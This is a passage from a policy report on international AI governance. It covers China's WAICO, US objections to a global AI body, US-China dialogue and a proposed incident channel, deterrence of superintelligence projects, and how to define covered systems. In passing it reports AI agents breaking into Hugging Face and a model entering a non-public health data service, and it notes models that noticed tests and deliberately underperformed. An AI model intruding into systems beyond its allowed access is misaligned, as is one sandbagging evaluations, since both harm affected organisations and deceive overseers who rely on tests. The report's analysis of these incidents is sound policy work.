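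There is good evidence that China promotes its models and its institutions together. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Chinese officials and executives at a UN conference told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help their economies. Pakistan, Russia and Zambia all signed the WAICO agreement. One speaker, Wang, who runs a government-backed research institute, argued that the rest of the world needs a choice, and countries that now depend on American companies have reason to agree.

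Open-weight models seem less likely to create such a trap, since a government could keep running a downloaded copy after a quarrel with Beijing. Dependence is more likely to come from data centres, trained staff and technical standards, which are expensive to replace. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralist or will in practice lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, since most of them have limited technical capabilities.

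The members are also not a solid bloc. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. A few weeks earlier, Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Governments that want training and investment from both sides have little reason to vote with Beijing on everything. With 38 members voting, any 13 could block a proposal.

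WAICO could probably do the most good on safety by testing open-weight models, as a joint safety institute might. Members will be running these models in hospitals, banks and government offices. By testing them, members could train their own specialists and publish what they found. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made a related offer in Geneva in July, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. To be credible, a WAICO testing group would have to be free to publish results that embarrassed the host country's companies.

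## The case against a global body

The US government opposes any global institution to govern AI. Because the United States has three quarters of the known large-cluster compute, its refusal alone could defeat an inspection agency or a halt to AI development. American officials have given several reasons, which call for different answers. Some people who are far more worried about frontier AI than the White House is also distrust a global body, because they think it would be too weak or too powerful.

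### What US officials have said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He would rely on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen, and independent nations rather than "bureaucratic management". He also listed existential risk among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

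President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, which he has repeatedly and falsely called a hoax.

In November he seemed to go further. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his term for AI in general. Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) instead reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because "robust"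 regulation would also include strict national laws. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, also uses "robust". It adds that he announced no new order or bill and wanted to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully.

### Growth and the race with China

Trump told the UN he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Delay does harm people, such as patients who die before a new drug arrives. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, since the public blames them for accidents but rarely notices an invention that never appeared. A global regulator might be worse than a national one in this respect, because many governments would have to agree before it could drop a bad rule.

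How much this counts against a global body depends on what the body does. A cap on training runs would cost a great deal, whereas a common test might save companies money if it replaced several national ones. Governments could record how long each review delays a release and what it finds. A few weeks' delay would be worthwhile if reviews often uncovered serious flaws that the developer had missed, but Trump's objection would look much stronger if they found almost nothing for years.

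The argument about China starts from Trump's claim that whoever masters AI first wins. On that view, a pause would let Beijing win, and Beijing might also break the rules in secret. American officials also see international bodies as part of the contest. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the aim "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* notes.

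This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but the draft treaty to halt superintelligence would bind China from the first day. The main question for the treaty is whether each side could verify that the other had stopped. It is also unclear whether the race has a winner. A short delay could be decisive if AI systems speed up AI research enough for the leader to pull steadily ahead, but if followers keep catching up, being first brings only a temporary advantage. The short and fairly steady lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that followers are keeping up, at least among models the public can use.

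### Sovereignty, the UN and censorship

In its October 2025 statement, the United States insisted that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took Kratsios to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. Sovereignty can be defended on democratic as well as nationalist grounds, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not the head of an international agency.

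Supporters of a global body can answer that states use their sovereignty when they sign treaties, and that most treaties let them leave. In the same statement, the United States called compliance with arms control agreements "essential" and predicted that AI would increase confidence in those agreements, so it does not object to verification itself. It also imposes rules on others, having just moved to stop data centres in several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Supporters could test the sovereignty objection by offering the United States a narrow obligation that binds every party equally, such as the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council. If it refused even that, sovereignty would probably not be its only reason.

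Distrust of the UN is better supported. Many of its procedures date from "an era of telegrams", as the Stimson Center puts it, and its scientific panel's preliminary report came ten months after the resolution creating the panel. Russia also objects to the makeup of the UN's most powerful organ, the Security Council. It told the Council in 2025 that Western states were over-represented there and that a small group would end up deciding which uses of AI were responsible. It wanted bodies in which every country takes part equally, the kind Washington trusts least. A separate agency with its own treaty could avoid some UN procedures, but its founders would still have to settle this dispute over representation.

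Trump's comparison with global warming also suggests that experts exaggerate dangers to gain control. That is harder to believe when the warnings come from people who sell the technology. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that on 12 September Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and called for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier laboratories. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, thought the fears overblown. Trump called the threat a "hoax". A sceptic can still suspect that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Incidents are better evidence than anyone's motives. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and that happened regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain from regulation.

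Kratsios also warned that overregulation centralises control of AI and makes "tyranny and conquest" more likely. People who fear censorship could add that a body that decides which models are safe might go on to decide what they may output, and that governments that censor their own citizens would have votes in it. The usual answer is to limit the body to dangers such as pathogens and hacking and leave speech to each country, as OpenAI suggested in 2023. The two overlap somewhat, because preventing models from explaining how to make a pathogen also restricts speech.

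National control doesn't remove the risk of political interference in AI either. Common Dreams (2026) described an order against "woke AI" as Trump's most notable AI regulation up to February 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June presidential memorandum directs the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. If a new global body began by setting standards for acceptable political opinions, it would confirm the fear of political interference, whereas starting with standards for testing pathogen risks would be evidence against it.

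### Voluntary access at home

The administration still supports some oversight of AI companies. Trump said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He has also written that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Roytburg notes that the government has used some of this power against Anthropic, by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and stalling the release of its Mythos model.

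Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a gentler procedure. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

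Supporters can say that the order lets officials see new models within weeks, without a treaty and without a regulator that could block a release for years. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never mentions testing. It gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the standards institute that houses CAISI only a consultative role. CAISI has its own agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it is unclear whether that work will be connected to the process the order sets up.

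Access tied to release also does little about a model that a company uses only internally. Foreign governments learn nothing from a classified process, so it cannot reassure Beijing. The order would look much stronger if every leading developer took part and at least one delayed a release because of what officials found. If even one developer with a dangerous model refused to take part, that would show the weakness of a voluntary scheme.

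### Pax Silica and coalitions of democracies

The United States prefers to choose its partners abroad. In 2025, Kratsios offered allies complete packages of American AI technology on which they could build "sovereign AI ecosystems". Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates, covers the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. It had 24 signatories as of August, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement from the summit in favour of growth through AI.

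Pax Silica brings together countries that matter to chip production, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based. It has no common safety tests and no power over model developers, so it is an alternative to a global body only for those who think supply is the main problem. But one of its projects could help inspectors. The State Department plans a platform that records the origin of chips and minerals to speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Belfield's inspection plan needs a similar registry for AI chips. Customs officers could test whether such records stay accurate before anyone tried to base an arms control agreement on them.

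A coalition of democracies could take on safety as well as supply. Its members already share intelligence, and they could agree on standards without reconciling their political systems with China's. But democracies disagree about AI too. Shortly before Trump's September speech, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China supported them. The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting framework for developers, was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

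Britain will take the issue to a wider group in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes China. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council he wanted a single set of global standards. If the G7's friendly governments can't agree on one compulsory test, the case for starting with democracies will be weaker than it looks, and the G20 is unlikely to agree on one either.

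### Deterrence without an institution

Another alternative is deterrence, which needs neither an agency nor trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers could be restrained by fear that rivals would sabotage their AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

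The argument begins with a country that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its rivals would fear being dominated if the country kept control of the system, and all dying if it lost control. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, military force. A government that expected sabotage would not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this situation already existed and that governments should make it more stable.

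Deterrence requires the expected loss from an attempt to exceed the expected gain. Let *p* be the chance that rivals detect and stop the project, *G* the gain from success and *L* the loss from being stopped. The condition holds only if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain equals the loss, *p* must exceed 50 per cent. If the gain is ten times the loss, *p* must exceed about 91 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would therefore be hard to deter.

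Getting *p* that high is difficult because an attempt to build superintelligence may look like ordinary business. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a large data centre might be training a forbidden system or serving customers. Rivals could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. They would also have to act before the work was complete, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation afterwards, and this gives a nervous government a reason to strike early. Sabotage may only delay a project, since the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war, so the threat may not be believable.

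Defenders can reply that every other plan eventually faces the same problem. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence also allows members to attack a violator's data centres as a last resort, and no agency could force Washington or Beijing to obey it. But under a treaty, governments would at least know in advance what counts as a violation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves suggested that inspections could help states tell threatening projects from acceptable ones, which is part of what an inspection agency would do. Their plan also offers little protection against accidents with models that nobody regards as a bid for dominance.

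Governments could gather some evidence by asking their intelligence agencies to identify the purpose of large domestic training runs without inside information, and then checking the answers. Frequent mistakes would be a strong reason to prefer inspectors.

### Doubts among supporters of safety

Some supporters of strong safety rules fear that a weak agency would do harm by reassuring everyone. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in 2025 that scientists did not know how to design AI systems that would not harm people. An agency that certified models anyway might give companies an official excuse for taking risks.

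If 10 of 100 new models were dangerous and the agency's tests caught eight, two dangerous models would reach the public instead of ten. But if hospitals, banks and laboratories trusted certified models with five times as much access to their systems, and harm rose in proportion, the expected damage would be the same as without the agency. With better tests or more cautious users, the agency would reduce that damage.

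Bengio himself concluded that governments need more safety research and agreements they can verify. At the Security Council in September 2026, he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). An agency would be less likely to give false assurance if it published what it had tested and what had gone wrong, without declaring any model safe. Researchers could also give the agency models with deliberately hidden faults and publish the share of those faults it missed, so that governments would know how far to trust a test that found no problems.

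A strong agency could concentrate power. Whoever controlled a body that could ration chips or run the only frontier laboratory might dominate everyone else. Supporters of safety partly agree with Kratsios on this point, and Amodei and Altman also told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. The danger is greatest for a joint project with a monopoly and slight for a scientific panel. Inspectors who can examine a data centre but cannot train models or decide who uses them pose a risk somewhere between the two.

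The United States and China already have most of the compute, so power would be concentrated even without a global body. An institution could reduce or increase this concentration, depending on whether one member could direct its inspectors, whether courts or other members could overturn its decisions, and whether a country could leave without losing the chips it already had.

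## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States rejects a global body but talks to China about AI. Leaders or senior officials of the two countries discussed the subject in Geneva and Lima in 2024, and in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. They have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and have promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. The only evidence for much of the rest is what one side said afterwards.

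### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director of President Biden's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China sent officials from the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. Neither country put its arms control officials in charge.

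Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Lima commitment was relatively easy to make because neither government had to reveal anything about its models or agree on how to test them. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI systems that report an incoming missile or recommend a response, and a leader with only minutes to decide might follow the recommendation. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to check.

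### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed in January 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Beijing announced this as a formal result of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to the Asia Society. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it.

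The trade negotiators then took over the AI talks. Fudan University's explanation was that the two trade teams already met often, and it expected the talks to lean toward matters such as export controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng kept chip controls out of their AI discussion in New York on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. As of the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

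China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That wording is compatible with the two countries having already discussed AI in Geneva, at a meeting run by diplomats.

Trump and Xi described their positions differently when Xi visited Washington that week. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control".

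The summit did produce an agreement, which both governments published. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
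| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text keeps the old name. In November, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the new term in quotation marks and used the ordinary word for AI elsewhere.

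The two texts probably cover the same systems, but an official who read "SI incident" in the older sense of superintelligence would conclude there was nothing to report. Defining the term in one sentence would prevent this misreading.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

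### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American expectations in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

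Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In its account of the meeting, China repeated that AI should always remain under human control.

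The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third might allow that if a person had ordered the operation. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so no text shows which version the leaders meant. Any of the three would go further than the Lima agreement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

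It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. EconoTimes noted that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the Shenzhen summit, and neither appears to have published results from such a session by early December. They may have met privately, or they may be counting the summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the promised session. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

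### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have published very little about it. Bessent said in November that either government could use it to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

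Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the threshold matters. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If either had happened to a Chinese company or agency, Washington would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. Under the September wording, which referred to national security, it could have chosen not to in both cases. Under the November wording, it would probably have had to report the July break-in, and perhaps the June incident.

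Bessent's phrase refers only to a government's own models, which leaves another gap. Someone in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital. Beijing might not know about the attack, and might not regard the model as its responsibility once it was public. The United States would know, but would have no incident with its own model to report. A rule based on who was harmed, as well as whose model was used, would cover this case.

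It is also unclear who would report first. The developer usually has the logs that show what a model did, so a government can't pass on a warning until the company notices the problem and reports it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. Requiring companies to inform their government within a fixed number of hours would speed up the channel more than a better connection between the capitals would.

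How fast the channel needs to be depends on the incident. The American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. That requires an official on duty day and night with the authority to say "this was not us". A warning that a new model can find flaws in power grid software could wait a few days, but it needs engineers who can explain the finding. Neither government has said whether the channel is meant for both purposes.

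*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a bilateral channel that would carry only technical information about incidents and impose no enforceable commitments. Officials would also use it regularly outside emergencies, so that it worked when they needed it. Making it voluntary would help both governments accept it. But if Beijing heard nothing for a year, for example, it couldn't tell whether American laboratories had had no serious incidents or Washington had chosen not to mention them.

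### The hotline of 1963

Reports often compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to build after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ordinary diplomatic messages proved too slow. A telegraph messenger collected the Soviet ambassador's reports to Moscow, and the ambassador recalled, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the embassy "could only pray" the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. Leaders later used the hotline to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

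Such a link works well for explaining the purpose of military movements. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used one to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the planes but could not see why they had been sent.

An AI incident would be harder to explain, because the government receiving the message might have seen only strange network traffic, and the government sending it might not yet know what its own company's model had done. A false denial would also be hard to disprove. Still, an early message that an attack was not deliberate could give engineers time to examine the evidence.

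The record of crisis links between the United States and China is less encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two countries have since agreed on several links, but according to War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. This is a good reason to favour routine use. An official who speaks to the same counterpart every month is more likely to answer a call during a crisis, unless leaders have ordered officials not to.

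### Those who can test and those who can commit

The Asia Society blames much of the slow progress on an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model cannot commit their government to anything, while the officials who can make commitments don't know how to test one. The main bodies show how widely the two kinds of power are spread:

| Body | What it can do | What it lacks |
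|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Leads the talks, with access to the president | Has a small staff and little background in AI |
| CAISI | Tests models from five leading developers | Cannot block a release; its agreements are voluntary |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Assesses cyber capabilities, with great influence in government | As a spy agency, is an awkward partner for early talks |
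| Department of Energy | Has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 | Has no general power over AI models |
| State Department | Handles diplomacy and arms control | Does not test frontier models |
| **China** | | |
| Commerce and foreign ministries | Take part in international talks | Cannot direct the security, military or planning agencies |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services for public use | Does not specialise in frontier risks |
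| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Have strong cyber expertise and enforcement powers | Often stay out of view in diplomacy |
| CnAISDA | Connects institutes, some of which test models | Does not test models itself and cannot negotiate |

Suppose Beijing reported an American AI agent inside a Chinese power company's network. The Treasury could receive the message, but it would need CAISI or the NSA to judge whether a model was responsible, and the developer to supply the logs. CAISI could then explain what had happened but could not order the developer to shut the agent down. China's commerce ministry might have sent the alert but not be allowed to share the security ministries' evidence.

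The Asia Society argues that this gap was also the main reason the 2024 channel did not survive the change of president. Diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, and the bodies with technical knowledge or power over frontier models had no lasting part in it. When those staff left and the State Department's envoy position disappeared, nobody had ongoing work that depended on the channel.

This is plausible, but technical staff would not necessarily have saved the talks. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its test results. A president who wanted to end talks with China could have overruled CAISI as easily as he could overrule the diplomats. The Lima commitment also shows that leaders can agree on something simple without support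 from expert bodies.

The gap matters more for the incident channel, because officials will have to tell real incidents from false alarms. The two governments could narrow it without creating new agencies. Each could name one political official and one technical deputy, and give the deputy standing permission to share a short list of facts, such as which system was involved and whether it was still running. CnAISDA would need help from one of its members that tests models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. American officials, including those at CAISI, have had little serious contact with that community so far.

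### Mistrust and domestic politics

The talks face other obstacles besides staffing. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. China called the charge "groundless". Some Chinese researchers say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, which officials in Washington can easily take as a request for American technology. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media attributed Washington's interest in the talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

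The Shenzhen summit followed the same pattern. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a frank report about one of those models would lead to more restrictions. The governments could reduce this fear by agreeing that neither would use an alert as grounds for sanctions, though this promise would be hard to enforce.

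Domestic politics affects what each leader can say. Trump has publicly rejected global control of AI, so he can accept a quiet channel run by the Treasury more easily than a signed list of joint rules. Roytburg noticed this difference between Trump's public position and his government's private diplomacy. Xi can present China as the responsible power by talking about human control, and general statements are enough for that.

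Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides need to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities for the incident channel to work, but don't need to trust each other first. He suggested named contact points, a common classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Naming a contact point reveals almost nothing, so mistrust is a poor reason not to do it. If the governments have named contact points by the Miami summit but still can't agree on which incidents to report, mistrust will look like a bigger obstacle than bureaucracy.

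## Which systems and which dangers to cover

Before governments can inspect AI systems or report incidents, they have to agree on which systems and dangers to cover. Chinese, European and American documents name several of the same dangers, but they sometimes use the same phrase for different things, and they overlap little in which systems they cover.

### One word, two meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in preventing attacks. As a result, one Chinese national standard has two English titles. Its drafters translated the title as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", while translators at Georgetown University chose *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

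The standard deals mostly with what chatbots tell the public. It lists 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

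Suppose the United States and China both approved the sentence "Each side will ensure that developers test frontier models for safety before release." Chinese officials could say they already do this, because developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before launch. American officials would probably be thinking of tests of whether a model can hack or help with weapons. Both governments could then report full compliance even though neither had run the tests the other wanted.

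The pass marks would differ too. Under the Chinese standard, at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. That may be good enough for offensive remarks, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be very dangerous.

This has already caused a disagreement about what Chinese companies promised. In December 2024, 17 of them signed a pledge whose English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophes. China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also helped write the content standard and probably understood the phrase in that standard's sense. The companies may well have meant both preventing catastrophes and controlling content.

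"Loss of control" is another phrase that needs care, because Chinese and American experts have defined it differently. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), they found early on that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions, so each team wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives a similar definition but adds a second kind of loss of control, in which terrorists gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons through a model.

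If terrorists used a Chinese model to design a pathogen, American experts would call it misuse, because the model did what its users asked. Chinese experts could call it loss of control. If an agreement required countries to report every "loss of control" incident, the Chinese text might therefore cover this case while the English text did not.

Americans also disagree among themselves about how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The Brookings experts define a catastrophic risk as one that could permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, about 68 million people in the United States, or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

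The broad meaning of *anquan* can also bring a trade dispute into discussions of AI safety. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes the country's main official list of AI risks. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software as a supply-chain risk. If Washington signed a promise to reduce "AI safety risks", Beijing could cite this list when asking for access to chips.

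A shared dictionary would help, but an agreement could avoid most of these problems by naming specific dangers, such as a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in power grid software. The glossaries are more useful for explaining why the two sides chose different words. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the talks, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the experts identify where their views of risk differ.

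### Ways to define a covered system

China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). An agreement needs a rule for identifying the few it should cover. Existing rules select systems by training compute, tested capability, developer size, or use.

Training compute is the easiest to measure. A developer knows the number of FLOP before a run begins, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples would reach that level in about 28 hours. California's 2025 law starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, while the draft treaty to halt superintelligence has a ceiling of 10²⁴.

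A fixed number also goes out of date. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, and it can miss a small model trained only on biological data. A fixed number would be politically awkward too, because the United States has five times as much known large-cluster compute as China, so a high threshold would mostly catch American models at first. The US government would worry about an equally capable Chinese model efficient enough to stay below it.

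Capability tests come closer to measuring what people are afraid of. The classified process in the US executive order of June 2026 relies on a benchmark of hacking ability. According to the Asia Society, the process assesses whether a model can find software flaws, exploit them and affect critical infrastructure. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what officials consider dangerous, but it also prevents China from applying the same threshold.

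AI companies publish their own thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic issued the first such policy in 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and these policies influenced the laws in California, New York and the EU. Because a single threshold can make a company react too late, Google DeepMind added a lower tier that triggers an assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

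Whoever sets such a threshold can also change it. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, warns that a company can change its definitions so that a model it once classed as critical no longer counts, even though the model is no safer. The test also comes after training, when the dangerous model already exists and could be stolen. Test results can also understate what a model can do. TC260 describes cases in which models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

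A rule based on the developer's size spares universities and start-ups. California puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger when a company gives its best model away, and a state laboratory may have no revenue. A small firm can also retrain a powerful open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

China relies more on use to decide which systems to cover. Its content standard primarily targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260 grades risk by a system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Regulating by use lets regulators of hospitals or banks apply their own knowledge, and it doesn't burden harmless uses of a strong model. But use is a poor starting point for frontier AI, because some of the worst failures may happen before a model has any customers,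 as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

An international agreement would probably work best with a compute threshold that triggers a notification and a capability test that decides what the developer must do next. It would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, and the parties would need to lower the FLOP threshold regularly. They would also have to agree on at least one test that both sides could see. This may be easier for biology than for hacking, since the American hacking benchmark is already secret.

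### Leaving out military AI

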